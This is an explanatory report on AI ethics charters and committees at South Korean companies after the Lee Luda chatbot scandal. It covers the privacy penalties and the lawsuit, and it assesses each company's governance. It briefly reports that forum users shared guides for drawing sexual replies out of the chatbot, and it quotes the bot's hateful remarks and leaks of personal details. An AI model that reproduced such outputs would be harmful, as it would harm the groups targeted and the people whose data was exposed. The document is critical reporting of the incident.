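# AI ethics committees and charters at South Korean companies after the Lee Luda scandal

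## What happened with the Lee Luda chatbot?

Lee Luda was a Korean-language chatbot that Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and took down less than three weeks later. By then users were sharing screenshots of its hateful replies about minorities, and it had repeated personal details from the private messages the company had used to build it. In April 2021 South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), penalised Scatter Lab, the first time it had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, a 2025 conference paper by Oh, treats the affair as the start of a nationwide debate about AI ethics.

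Part of that debate concerns what companies should do without a law to compel them. An AI ethics charter is a company's published statement of the principles it says it follows in building and using AI. An AI ethics committee, under whatever name, is a standing body inside a company that reviews or decides AI ethics questions. An external advisory committee is a panel of people not employed by the company that gives advice but does not make decisions. The large Korean companies Naver, Kakao, LG, Samsung, SK Telecom, KT and NCSOFT have charters or bodies of this sort. Scatter Lab was much smaller but had links to two of them. The games company NCSOFT was one of its investors, and the private messages came from KakaoTalk, Kakao's messaging app, which over 90% of South Koreans use.

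### Three weeks on Facebook Messenger

Scatter Lab had been making apps that analyse conversations since 2011 and had raised more than 6.4 billion won (about $5 million). It gave Luda the persona of a 20-year-old female college student and an Instagram page, and wanted the chatbot to become everyone's first AI friend. More than 750,000 people talked to it. According to Lee's Korea Times report from the time, *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, over 80% of them were teenagers.

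Within a week, on 30 December, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on Arca.live, a male-dominated forum. Users of such sites then shared guides for getting sexual replies out of the bot and turning it into a "sex slave". Scatter Lab did not suspend the service, and on 8 January 2021 it issued a statement that Oh calls defensive. According to Lee, the company said Luda already had a filter for certain keywords and would settle down after more training.

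Meanwhile, people had started asking Luda for its opinions. Asked about lesbians, it replied, "I hate them, they are creepy." It called disabled people "wrong" and seats reserved for pregnant women on buses and trains "disgusting". Users could get these replies just by naming a group and asking about it. Luda also gave users real names, bank accounts, and addresses down to the building and flat number.

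Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January according to Oh, or 12 January according to Lee, and said that Luda's remarks did not represent the firm's values. Lee attributes the suspension to mounting criticism of those remarks, while Oh thinks the privacy allegations were decisive. Oh also credits the PIPC's intervention at one point, though the PIPC did not open its investigation until 12 January. By either date, nearly two weeks had passed since the first public evidence of abuse.

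In the suspension notice, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, compared Luda to an immature child that had only just begun to talk with people. Oh objects that the comparison shifts responsibility from the developers to everyone who chatted with the bot. The comparison also fits the software poorly, because Luda did not learn from conversations after its release. Users could provoke a bad reply, but they could not have taught Luda to give one. Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter bot that the company shut down within a day in 2016, did learn from what users told it.

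### How private messages became Luda's replies

The conversations used to build Lee Luda came from two earlier Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love promised to tell users whether someone liked them. A user uploaded an exported KakaoTalk chat and paid about $4.50, and the app analyzed details such as how quickly the other person replied and who usually wrote first. According to Verdict, a technology news site, the app had been downloaded 7.5 million times by 2020. Every upload contained both sides of a conversation, but the other person had not agreed to this and had no way of knowing about it.

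Press reports disagree about how many messages Scatter Lab took from this store for Luda. Lee reports 100 billion, citing the developers, and Oh reports more than 10 billion. The PIPC counted about 9.4 billion messages from around 600,000 users. Its investigators found that the company had used them in two different ways.

Scatter Lab trained its language model on the 9.4 billion messages without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also stored about 100 million sentences from the messages, all written by women in their twenties, to use as replies. When a user typed something, the software chose one of these sentences and sent it back. Oh adds that the company filtered out material that did not suit a female student, such as talk of military service or office work.

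So everything Luda said had once been typed by a real woman on KakaoTalk. That would explain how Luda could give out a full address. It may also partly explain the hateful replies, which puzzle Oh. Oh doubts that couples' chats are full of attacks on gay people, and notes that Scatter Lab never disclosed enough of the data for anyone to check. But a sentence like "I hate them, they are creepy" need not have been about lesbians originally, because the software could have selected it just for fitting the question.

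Separately, Scatter Lab leaked 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. It kept them there with its AI models from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as well as people's gender and whether the two speakers were friends or lovers.

### Why the consent did not count

In January 2021, Scatter Lab was still insisting that "there is no legal issue," Asia Economy reported. The company argued that users had already consented to the use of their data for Luda. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" among the purposes for collecting data, and logging in counted as agreeing to the policy. Scatter Lab considered Luda a new service covered by that clause.

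The PIPC rejected this on 28 April 2021. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) explains that, in the commission's view, people who merely logged in to a dating-advice app had not agreed to a new service that might show their own words to strangers. They could not have foreseen that use from the phrase "new service development" alone, so they could not guard against it. The commission concluded that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.

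Park, a partner at a Korean law firm, has some sympathy for companies in this position. A company with a mass of free text can hardly ask every author for permission again each time it has a new idea, so it words the original consent as vaguely as it can, and the vagueness then makes the consent invalid. Korean law also offers another route, which lets a company work on data for a new service if it first pseudonymises them by removing whatever identifies a person. But Park points out that finding every identifying detail in billions of casual messages is nearly impossible, and that companies have trouble telling how thorough they must be. This complaint is fair in hard cases, but Scatter Lab's was not one, since it had left phone numbers in the training data and had not pseudonymised the stored replies at all.

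The commission found eight breaches of the Personal Information Protection Act. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, gives the fullest list. In running Text At and Science of Love, Scatter Lab had:

- collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent
- processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent
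- kept the data of members who had left
- kept the data of users inactive for over a year, without deleting them or storing them apart
- failed to inform people clearly and obtain their consent

Scatter Lab had again used children's data without a guardian's consent, this time to build and run Luda, and had used the KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose they were collected for. The GitHub upload was also a violation, because the law forbids anyone who shares pseudonymised data with others to include information that could identify a person. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English-language account of the decision, puts the number of children at over 200,000 across the three services, none of which checked users' ages at sign-up.

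### The penalty and the lawsuit

The penalties totaled 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. According to the news agency Yonhap, 55.5 million won was a penalty surcharge and 47.8 million won was an administrative fine. Oh's figure of 133 million won is a mistake. The total was about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users, and less than 2% of what investors had put into the company. The PIPC also ordered the company to correct its practices.

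Yoon Jong-in, the commission's chairman, said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed about the case and that the debate had been more intense than ever. He hoped the result would guide other AI companies and lead them to strengthen their own supervision. To help them, the commission planned a self-checklist on personal data for developers of AI services and visits to firms by advisers.

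Users had meanwhile gone to court. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports 286 applicants on the joint-lawsuit website the evening before the first round of sign-ups closed in January 2021. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found no clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected the company's fallback defences that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", which needs no consent.

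The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) to each affected user. MLex reported in July 2025 that Scatter Lab had appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), so the ruling may change. If the award stands, Scatter Lab will owe considerably more in damages than the regulator, the PIPC, made it pay. Payments to 259 users at the top rate would exceed the PIPC's entire penalty.

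### Scatter Lab's checklist and the second Luda

When the PIPC and the state internet agency inspected Scatter Lab's offices in January 2021, the company was promising to keep data out of Luda's database in future, but it had not explained how anyone could request deletion. Users wanted it to destroy all the KakaoTalk data. After the commission's April decision, the company changed its tone, speaking of "a heavy sense of social responsibility" and promising to follow the commission's orders.

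Scatter Lab published its own first set of ethical rules in early 2022, after the scandal. In August it replaced them with an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist", written with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state-funded policy institute, and with academics, lawyers and civic organisations. The company released a second version of Luda late in 2022.

The checklist follows the South Korean government's first ethics guidelines for AI, drawn up in December 2020, the month Luda first appeared. The guidelines had no legal force. They start from three principles: human dignity, the public good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. Ten requirements apply these principles: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, avoiding harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency.

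Oh examines the checklist line by line and criticizes it. Scatter Lab opens it with messages from users who missed Luda and calls the bot a "precious friend", but its remedies treat Luda as a technology with faults to repair, mostly in how the company handles data and trains the model. Scatter Lab addresses the sexual abuse in one sentence, saying that it has seriously considered the matter and continues to think about it. The company does not reconsider its choice to make the bot a young woman, which Oh regards as the root of the problem. Its chief product officer had defended that choice in a broadcast interview, saying that most of the development team were women and that the product was aimed at teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh replies that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men.

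Oh criticized a document and did not study the relaunched Luda, whose filter could be much better than the thin paragraph on harassment suggests. The criticism of the persona is harder to dismiss. None of the government's ten requirements covers whether a product should have a gender or an age, so a company could work through all ten in good faith without considering this. Scatter Lab had also brought in quite a few outsiders, but that did not help here.

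### What the privacy law did not reach

Scatter Lab's data protection failure was one of compliance. All eight breaches violated a law already in force, and an ordinary data protection lawyer could have caught most of them before launch. The company did not need an ethics committee to notice that its relationship app never asked users their age, or that the company still held former users' data.

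None of the eight breaches concerned the hateful replies that made Luda notorious. South Korea has no comprehensive anti-discrimination law, as Oh notes, and its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect only in January 2026. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent for every message, the PIPC would have had no case, even if Luda had said the same things about lesbians.

Jeon Chang-bae, chairman of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, told the Korea Times that the developers should have run enough simulations and beta tests before opening the service to the public. He was asking for competent testing more than for ethics. Users drew out the offensive replies so easily that even modest testing would probably have found them, though testers would have had to think of typing in "lesbian" or "pregnant woman". The use of a keyword filter suggests that the team was thinking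 about rude words rather than opinions.

The persona is the clearest case for an ethics review, because it involved nothing that could be tested and broke no rule. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, wrote at the time that women of that age easily become targets of sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen differently. Every uploaded chat also included a partner who had not been asked for permission, which is at least partly a matter for ethics review. The reported findings do not single out these partners, but a reviewer who asked whose words were being used would have noticed the problem immediately.

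It is less clear whether Scatter Lab would have listened to a reviewer. By 8 January 2021 the company knew what users were doing to Luda, and it defended the service. A reviewer who could not stop the launch or shut the bot down afterwards could have told the company little that it did not already know from the news.

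## What did the companies promise, and was it a response to Lee Luda?

*A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) dates Kakao's AI ethics charter to January 2018 and Samsung's principles to 2019, both before the Lee Luda scandal. Yet the usual account is that the scandal scared Korean technology companies into writing their charters, and the article likewise calls it a "clarion call" to the industry and treats the charters as the response. Naver published in February 2021, only five weeks after Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot, which would have been quick work for a large company starting from nothing.

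The government issued its AI ethics guidelines on 23 December 2020, the day the chatbot launched, but newspapers at the time also placed them after the scandal. In May 2021, Cha's *AI Ethics Triggered by 'Iruda'... Current Status of Overseas Regulations* reported that South Korea had established basic principles of AI ethics after the "Iruda" incident (another romanisation of Lee Luda).

The timing at SK Telecom and NCSOFT is more consistent with a response to Lee Luda, since both published their first AI ethics texts later in 2021. LG followed in August 2022 and KT only in March 2024.

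### Kakao, Samsung and Naver had already started

Kakao published its Algorithm Ethics Charter in January 2018, the first in the Korean industry. It made five commitments: to develop algorithms for human benefit and within society's ethics, to avoid biased results, to handle training data according to social norms, to prevent manipulation, and to explain algorithms to users. Kakao's *AI Ethics* limits the duty to explain to what "does not compromise corporate competitiveness", so Kakao can decline to explain anything commercially valuable.

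Kakao added a clause on social inclusion to its charter in 2019, one on children in 2020 and one on privacy in 2022. The charter had gone four years without a privacy clause, and Kakao added one after the Lee Luda scandal, which involved KakaoTalk messages. Kakao (2024) lists the addition without giving a reason, so a link to the scandal is only a reasonable guess.

Kakao's principles against hate speech are weaker evidence of a response to Lee Luda than their timing suggests. Kang, in *Naver "Deeply Sympathizes with Kakao's 'Principle to Eradicate Hate Speech'"*, reported in February 2021 that Kakao had set them after the chatbot's remarks became a social issue. But by Kakao's own record, the work began in January 2020. The company brought in its media advisory committee that March, presented interim research on 22 September, wrote a draft in November and consulted on it into early December.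 It first applied the principles on 13 January 2021, a day or two after Scatter Lab suspended Luda.

They also deal with a different problem. Kakao used them to amend its rules on what users may post, adding appearance, illness, gender identity and sexual orientation to the list of protected characteristics. The rules cover only public posts, not private KakaoTalk conversations. The connection with AI came later, when Kakao commissioned a "coding book" of definitions for labelling hate speech, which it planned to use to train its comment filters, according to Lee's *Kakao Produces 'Coding Book' to Address Hate Speech*.

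If Kakao did anything quickly because of Lee Luda, it was probably the AI ethics training it gave all its employees in February 2021. The timing fits, and a company can arrange a training course, unlike a year of consultation, in a few weeks.

Nothing connects Samsung's AI ethics commitments with Lee Luda. In 2018 it became the first Korean company to join the Partnership on AI, a US-based non-profit in which technology companies and civil society groups discuss AI practice. Park and colleagues date Samsung's own principles, on fairness, transparency and accountability, to 2019, and add that it wrote detailed internal guidelines to apply them. Yet Cha described Samsung in May 2021 as still working on AI ethics standards. Both accounts can be true if the principles came first and the guidelines later, but the principles had evidently attracted little attention. On its *Digital Responsibility*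 page, Samsung presents AI ethics as part of a "human-centered philosophy", beside accessibility and digital wellbeing.

Naver later traced the work on its five principles to early 2020, before the scandal, although their publication date of 17 February 2021 makes them look like a reaction to it. Naver gave this history in a joint report with the AI Policy Initiative at Seoul National University (SAPI), its partner since 2018. In early February 2020 SAPI sent Naver reference material for drawing up principles, and Naver's policy researchers then worked with SAPI on a study of the company's technology and philosophy. Naver's technology leaders reviewed a draft in November 2020, and the partners made their final revisions late that year. Naver presented the result to staff on 3 February 2021, two weeks before publication.

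This history comes from the two parties that gain most from looking far-sighted. ETNews reported in February 2021 that Naver's discussions predated the incident, but it was covering their launch event. Still, the history includes a convincing detail that no one had an obvious reason to invent. In November 2020 the drafters dropped the word "reliable" from the clause on safety because readers of the Korean might take it to mean "trustworthy", a much larger aim. Yong Lim, who directed SAPI, co-wrote *A Tough Balancing Act* with two others, so he knew that Naver's draft was older than the scandal. He and his co-authors may mean only that Lee Luda made companies re-examine what they were already doing, which is easier to believe.

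In its principles Naver undertakes to:

- put people first and treat AI as an everyday tool
- avoid unjust discrimination
- give users reasonable explanations
- design services that do not harm people
- protect privacy beyond what the law requires

Naver explains its safety principle in terms of threats to life and physical harm, so hateful replies from a chatbot would have to be covered by what it says about discrimination.

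Naver hedges most on explanations. It accepts a duty to explain its AI but adds that "the method and level of reasonable explainability for AI can vary" by context, and it promises an explanation when users ask or "when necessary". Naver decides what is reasonable and necessary, so it could tell a shopper in one line why a product appeared, or say nothing until asked, and keep its promise either way. The company's reason is that long or difficult explanations would make its services less convenient. That is sensible for song recommendations, but less so for a system that makes decisions about people. The version that Naver (2021) now keeps under its AI Safety Center has the same wording.

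### SK Telecom and NCSOFT acted within months

SK Telecom announced seven values on 13 May 2021: social value, harmlessness, technical stability, fairness, transparency, privacy and continuous innovation. Some of these make specific commitments, such as fairness, under which the company promises to manage its AI so that it does not discriminate by sex, religion, nationality or race. Continuous innovation is a business aim and does not limit how the company uses AI.

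The science ministry's strategy for trustworthy AI and SK Telecom's rebranding explain the timing of the company's AI values at least as well as the Lee Luda scandal does. SK Telecom announced the values 15 days after the PIPC penalised Scatter Lab, but also on the same day that the ministry announced its strategy. In *Putting AI Ethics into the Management System* (2021), SK Telecom explains that it had declared at the start of the year that it would become an "AI Company", and that it prepared the values through staff workshops, interviews with executives and a review of ethics standards at home and abroad. It does not mention Lee Luda, but the omission proves little because few companies would bring up another firm's disgrace in their own press release.

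The strongest circumstantial case for a response to Lee Luda is NCSOFT, which had invested in Scatter Lab. NCSOFT (2021) announced its AI Ethics Framework on 31 August 2021, together with its first sustainability report. The framework's three values are protecting users' data when developing AI, keeping the technology free of social bias, and making it easy to understand. As background, the company cited the spread of its AI from games into baseball and entertainment, and its support since 2020 for ethics teaching at MIT, Stanford and Harvard.

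In two articles from October 2022, however, NCSOFT described changes in its language research that match both halves of the scandal, hate speech and privacy. NCSOFT's *AI Ethics Framework: Unbiased* (2022) reports that at the beginning of 2021 the company set a target of filtering hateful expressions and started collecting and classifying them in earnest. NCSOFT's *AI Ethics Framework: Data Privacy* (2022) reports that it introduced a system for protecting personal information in response to "demands from the society" since 2021, and that it now removed identifying details from text it had previously stored intact. The second article cites a different privacy controversy, in which the Justice Ministry gave facial images to an AI developer. Even so, NCSOFT was an investor in Scatter Lab, and it was probably thinking of Lee Luda when it began filtering hate speech and cleaning its text data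 in 2021. The articles are much better evidence than anything in the charter because they describe what NCSOFT's researchers did.

NCSOFT was still applying its 2021 framework to game development in October 2024, according to Asia Economy's *"AI May Control Gamers"... Ethical Issues Engulfing the Industry*. It is unclear whether NC AI, the group's AI subsidiary, must now follow the framework, because NCSOFT wrote it for research centres inside the parent company. In June 2026 the parent listed "responsible technology" among the topics of its latest sustainability report, according to Asia Economy's *NC Publishes Sustainability Report Aligned with Business Strategy*, but that does not show which companies the framework binds.

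ESG explains the charters at more of these companies than Lee Luda does. Around 2021 they were building up their ESG programmes, the environmental, social and governance work on which outside agencies rate them. A charter is an easy addition to an ESG report, which gave companies a reason to want one even without a scandal. Kakao calls its hate speech principles an ESG activity. Kang's *NC Leading ESG Management in the Gaming Industry, Focusing on 'AI Ethics'* reported that NCSOFT set up an ESG committee in March 2021 and by June had made AI ethics one of its four themes. In 2022, LG presented its own principles as a step in ESG management.

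### LG, KT and the later revisions

LG (2022) published five values for AI on 24 August 2022, 19 months after Luda's suspension. The humanity value bars AI from infringing people's autonomy or dignity, and the fairness value bars unjust discrimination by characteristics such as sex, age and disability. LG also promised to check safety constantly to a global standard, give its staff clear responsibilities, and manage algorithms and data transparently. It added that it did not intend the principles to regulate research.

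LG acted too late for this to be a prompt response to Lee Luda, and ChatGPT can't have been the reason because it came out three months later. LG was working on a hate speech filter for services such as customer chatbots that would judge the context of a sentence as well as its words. Such a filter could have helped with Luda, but LG traces the idea to malicious online comments. LG AI Research's *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*, from January 2024, points to other influences. In it, the group's research arm kept the five values, stressed that its efforts were voluntary, and compared them with the government's 2020 guidelines and an ethics recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021.

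KT had sold an AI speaker, GiGA Genie, since January 2017, so it had a talking product on the market throughout the Lee Luda affair. It did not set its own AI principles until March 2024, three years later. It calls them ASTRI, for accountability, sustainability, transparency, reliability and inclusivity. The most specific commitment is that AI will not make the final decision on matters affecting human life. KT attributes the principles to its move into AI, the global trend towards responsible AI, and an earlier joint declaration by telecoms companies in Korea, Japan and China. It had also built its own large language model. Digital Today reports that KT still applied ASTRI in 2026, from the planning of an AI service to its use.

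SK Telecom revised its values in the same month that KT set ASTRI. In its new code, "T.H.E. AI", the company promises AI that draws on its experience as a telecoms operator with customer data, works without bias for all customers, and follows set ethical standards in development and operation, according to Mobile World Live. The Fast Mode reported that SK Telecom had planned to start by reviewing AI laws and trends at home and abroad, so it was already considering future regulation. In October 2026 it published standards for managing its in-house AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) from development to shutdown (Park Soo-hyung, 2026, in *SKT Controls AI Agents Too*).

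Kakao has revised its charter most often. In March 2023 it turned the old algorithm charter into principles for the whole group. By November 2024 it had added a clause on "user agency", which warns against excessive dependence on AI and commits Kakao to preventing uses that threaten people's physical, mental or social safety. The clause would have been relevant to Lee Luda, which was marketed to teenagers as their first AI friend, but it came almost four years after the scandal. Byeon Sun-yong, an ethics professor who helped write the clause, described it as a response to overdependence on AI services and obsession with them.

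Two further Kakao texts cover AI agents. Park Seo-rin (2026), in *Kakao: Declarations Alone Are Not Enough for AI Ethics*, reported on them from the company's developer conference on 13 October 2026. "Spirit" sets out standards for safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user agency, and transparency and reliability. "Norma" turns these standards into practical steps for staff. Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager for AI safety at Kakao, explained that an agent's answers can each be fine while the overall chain of actions goes wrong. Kakao therefore looks at who controls the agent, what goals and permissions it has, what resources it consults and how it interacts with others. On the day of the report, both texts and an accompanying checklist were in the last stage of internal and external review.

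Kakao based Norma on the national AI ethics principles, which the government issued on 21 August 2026. The seven principles replace the ten requirements of the 2020 guidelines and are grouped under three values: human dignity, the public good and the sustainability of humanity. Money Today (2026) attributed the revision to generative AI, agents and robots. The government expresses concern about overdependence on AI in the preamble to the joint ministries' *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), as Kakao had two years earlier.

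### Would the charters have protected private chats?

Suppose one of the seven companies' charters had bound Scatter Lab when it built Luda from private chats.

| Company | Closest promise | Would it have forbidden the reuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Handle training data by "social ethical norms" (2018); best efforts on users' privacy (2022) | Probably |
| Naver | Try to protect users' privacy beyond the law (2021) | Probably, for the people who uploaded chats |
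| SK Telecom | Obey privacy law strictly when handling data for AI (2021) | Only as far as the law did |
| NCSOFT | Protect users' data when developing AI (2021) | Not if it removed identifying details |
| LG | Manage the use of data transparently (2022) | No |
| KT | Manage AI transparently from data collection onwards (2024) | No |
| Samsung | Fairness, transparency and accountability (2019) | No |

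None of these promises includes the rule Scatter Lab broke, that personal data should be used only for the purpose it was collected for. Kakao's clause on following social norms in handling training data comes closest, because hardly anyone would consider it normal for a dating app to pass on couples' messages to strangers. But Scatter Lab believed in January 2021 that its users had consented, so it could also have believed it was following social norms.

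Naver makes the strongest written promise, although it commits only to "endeavor". Naver's promise, Kakao's 2022 clause and NCSOFT's framework all protect "users". Read literally, they do not protect the other person in a chat that a user uploads.

SK Telecom's promise to obey the law adds no new obligation, and the law leaves room for reusing pseudonymised data under its research exemption. Park and colleagues think the second Luda is more likely than the first to qualify for that exemption, since it composes its replies instead of retrieving whole sentences that real people wrote. NCSOFT says openly that developing technology for game chats means reviewing actual game chats. Its safeguards are removing personal details, training its staff and logging who looks at the data. Under such rules, Scatter Lab would have had to remove personal details from its messages but could then have used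 them.

LG and KT each chose five AI principles after the Lee Luda privacy scandal, and neither company made privacy one of them. Both still have to obey privacy law, and they may well have stricter internal rules. Kakao's charter deals most directly with training data, but it dates from almost three years before Lee Luda became known.

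## Who chairs the ethics bodies, and do outsiders sit on them?

Executives make the decisions about AI ethics at Kakao, KT, LG and Samsung. Kakao and KT also have outside experts, who only give advice. Kim Se-woong chaired Kakao's AI ethics committee as of July 2026. Bae Soon-min was KT's first chief responsible AI officer until she left around the end of March 2026.

### Kakao

Kakao set up a Privacy Advisory Committee of outside experts in October 2014, long before it had an AI ethics committee. The privacy committee's third panel took office on 10 May 2022. Lee's *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter* names the chair as Kim Il-hwan, a law professor at Sungkyunkwan University. The other members were two practising lawyers, Ko Hwan-gyeong and Lee Su-kyung, and three professors: Kwon Young-jun (law), Lee Kyung-ho (information security) and Choi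 Bo-reum (business).

Kakao credited this panel with the privacy clause that the company added to its charter that year. But Kakao announced the clause on 11 May, one day after the panel took office, so the clause was probably drafted earlier, and the new members may have done little more than approve it.

The Technology Ethics Committee, which Kakao launched on 25 July 2022, had very different members from the privacy committee, where the lawyers and professors stayed. According to Kang, in *Kakao Establishes Korea's First 'Technology Ethics Committee' to Strengthen Social Responsibility*, its chair was Lee Chae-young, the head of Kakao's technology division. Kang names three of the eight members, all chief technology officers of their companies: Ahn Yang-soo of Kakao Games, Na Ho-yul of Kakao Pay and Kim Ki-bum of Kakao Entertainment. They could get software changed, but they were also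 responsible for building it.

In November 2024, Kakao identified Lee Sang-ho as leader of the group's Technology Ethics Subcommittee. By July 2026, it had been renamed the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee, and Kim Se-woong chaired it. Park Seo-rin reported in October that the subcommittee draws up Kakao's policy and reviews it with participating affiliates. The group's ethics staff belonged to its ESG committee in 2024, but it is unclear whether the subcommittee now reports to that committee.

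Outsiders joined in 2026, as a separate external advisory committee. It held a first gathering in June and its first regular meeting on 29 July. Lee (2026), in *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*, lists seven members:

- Kim Myung-ju, director of the AI Safety Institute
- Jeong Byung-soo, who heads the UNICEF L&D Center
- Byeon Sun-yong, an ethics professor at Seoul National University of Education
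- Lee Sang-wook, a philosopher at Hanyang University
- Yoo Jae-yeon, who teaches social innovation at Hanyang as an adjunct
- Lee Min-seok, a software professor at Kookmin University
- Lee Won-tae, also a professor at Kookmin

Byeon is the professor who helped Kakao write its user agency clause in 2024, so he now advises on a policy that is partly his own. Kim Myung-ju directs the state AI safety institute provided for in the AI Basic Act, and could end up advising a company whose AI his staff have to examine. Neither problem is serious on a panel of seven, and experts in this field have often worked with one of its largest companies.

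Kakao has promised to reflect the panel's advice in its internal policies and to publicise the panel's activities. Those promises do not cover publishing the advice itself, which would let outsiders see when Kakao had rejected it.

Kakao also has a Compliance and Trust Committee, an independent body under Kim So-young that oversees the group's legal compliance. In late 2025 and early 2026, its members examined the compliance systems, boards and top management of Kakao companies and gave each company a list of improvements. According to *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management* (Kim, 2026), they put AI governance on the agenda of a workshop with about 30 affiliate representatives on 8 June 2026. The committee seems to have more leverage than the seven advisers, though it is not an AI ethics committee.

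This arrangement could change within weeks, because Kakao plans to split into Kakao AI, which will run KakaoTalk and the AI business, and KakaoX, which will manage the affiliates. Shareholders vote on 17 December 2026, and the two companies would start on 1 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Former Minister and Tax Chief Join Kakao AI's First Board* (2026). The subcommittee works across the group, so Kakao will have to decide which company it belongs to and whether it keeps any authority over the other.

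### KT

KT founded its Responsible AI Center in April 2024 and put Bae Soon-min in charge as chief responsible AI officer. By October that year, KT listed eight people at the centre, with Park Wan-jin as vice president under Bae. KT also had an internal committee drawn from its departments and an external one drawn from universities, companies and the public sector.

In a 2025 interview from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association (*Advancing Responsible AI*), Bae described another body, the Deployment Safety Board, through which top executives make the critical decisions on AI. Each product team also had to appoint its own responsible AI officer. According to KT (2025), management makes the final review before a launch, and important matters go to the board of directors' ESG Committee.

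KT's external committee was still running in early 2026 as the Responsible AI Advisory Committee, Digital Today reported. The GSMA describes its members as academics, start-ups and industry experts. KT does not appear to have published the members' names.

KT appointed a new chief executive, Park Yun-young, on 31 March 2026 and reorganised immediately. Digital Today reported that Bae had left, along with the chief technology officer and other senior AI staff, but named no successor to her. Her former deputy is still at KT. In July, Park Wan-jin, senior executive director of technology strategy at the new AX Future Technology Institute, spoke for KT on responsible AI at a United Nations event in Geneva, according to Asia Economy's *KT Discusses Standards for Responsible AI at UN Event*. It is unclear whether he or anyone else is now chief responsible AI officer, or whether KT has kept the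 post.

KT meanwhile appointed two new panels of outsiders on other subjects. The Personal Information Protection Advisory Committee, announced on 21 May 2026, has six members: four professors (including Yeom Heung-yeol of Soonchunhyang University), the secretary general of the Korea CPO Forum, and the head of JN Security, Digital Today reported. The Information Security Advisory Committee, announced on 10 July, has seven: four professors, two law firm advisers, and Park Chun-sik of the Korea Zero Trust Security Association. *KTCorporation Launches Information Security Advisory Committee* (Yun, 2026) explains that the first panel advises on how KT uses data and prevents leaks, while the second covers security strategy and technology, including AI security.

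These panels look like a response to KT's data breaches, for which the PIPC (2026) announced sanctions on 30 July. KT said it wanted to restore customer trust, and it named all thirteen advisers. It could also name its advisers on AI ethics.

### LG and Samsung

LG's AI Ethics Committee is part of LG AI Research and has no outside members. The *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (LG AI Research, 2026) describes the committee's members as internal executives who review ethical issues and make the final decision. The chair's name is unconfirmed. Honglak Lee and Woohyung Lim, the co-heads of LG AI Research, signed the report's foreword in February 2026, but that doesn't mean either chairs the committee.

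An AI Ethics Office under the committee coordinates the work. In 2025 LG AI Research added an AI Safety Task Force, in which ethics staff, model researchers and service planners work together. LG AI Research also has an "advocacy network" through which employees below executive rank help plan ethics seminars and can suggest policy changes, but not decide them.

At group level, LG has an AI Council of chief technology or digital officers and an AI Ethics Working Group. Ethics officers from the main affiliates meet in the working group every quarter to compare problems and discuss new regulation. The working group is consultative, so while the committee makes the final decisions at LG AI Research, a company such as LG Electronics probably makes its own decisions about its products.

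Samsung Electronics has an AI Governance Council drawn from several departments. *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, which the company last updated on 26 June 2026, mentions the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research (its research division) and the Compliance Team. The council supports and oversees AI development and takes important issues to the AI Strategy Committee, which the chief executive chairs. The document does not say who chairs the council, and it mentions no outsiders.

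This gives ethical objections a short route to the head of the company, who could certainly stop a product. But the committee's name suggests that its main job is to get Samsung ahead in AI, so it will have to weigh any ethical objection against the plans that objection would delay.

### SK Telecom, Naver and NCSOFT

At SK Telecom, one executive is responsible for both privacy and AI governance. In October 2026, Park Soo-hyung identified him as Cha Ho-beom, the chief privacy officer. Whether a committee oversees Cha is unconfirmed.

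A chief privacy officer who got involved while Lee Luda was still being planned would have asked where the messages came from, but might not have thought about the chatbot's opinions or persona. SK Telecom's AI values include fairness and harmlessness, so Cha's job is wider than a privacy officer's usual work, and how well he can do it depends a lot on whether his staff includes people who know about fairness and harmlessness.

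Naver has put its AI Safety Center in charge of its ethics principles. Who heads the centre, and whether a board or outside body oversees it, is unconfirmed. SAPI, an outside group, influenced the principles through its work on the drafts, but this does not give it a say in whether a particular Naver product follows them.

NCSOFT's nearest equivalent is the ESG committee of March 2021, which took AI ethics as one of its four themes. The company also had contact with outside scholars through the ethics teaching it supported at American universities, but this did not give them a seat in the company. The later rise of the subsidiary NC AI makes it harder to tell who is responsible for ethics. Shin Dong-hoon, previously KT's chief AI officer, joined NC AI in January 2026, but his move does not show who handles ethics, and it remains unclear whether that person would be at the subsidiary or the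 parent.

In the table, "unconfirmed" marks an open question and does not mean that the company has refused to answer it.

| Company | Body and founding date | Chair or head | Members and outsiders | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
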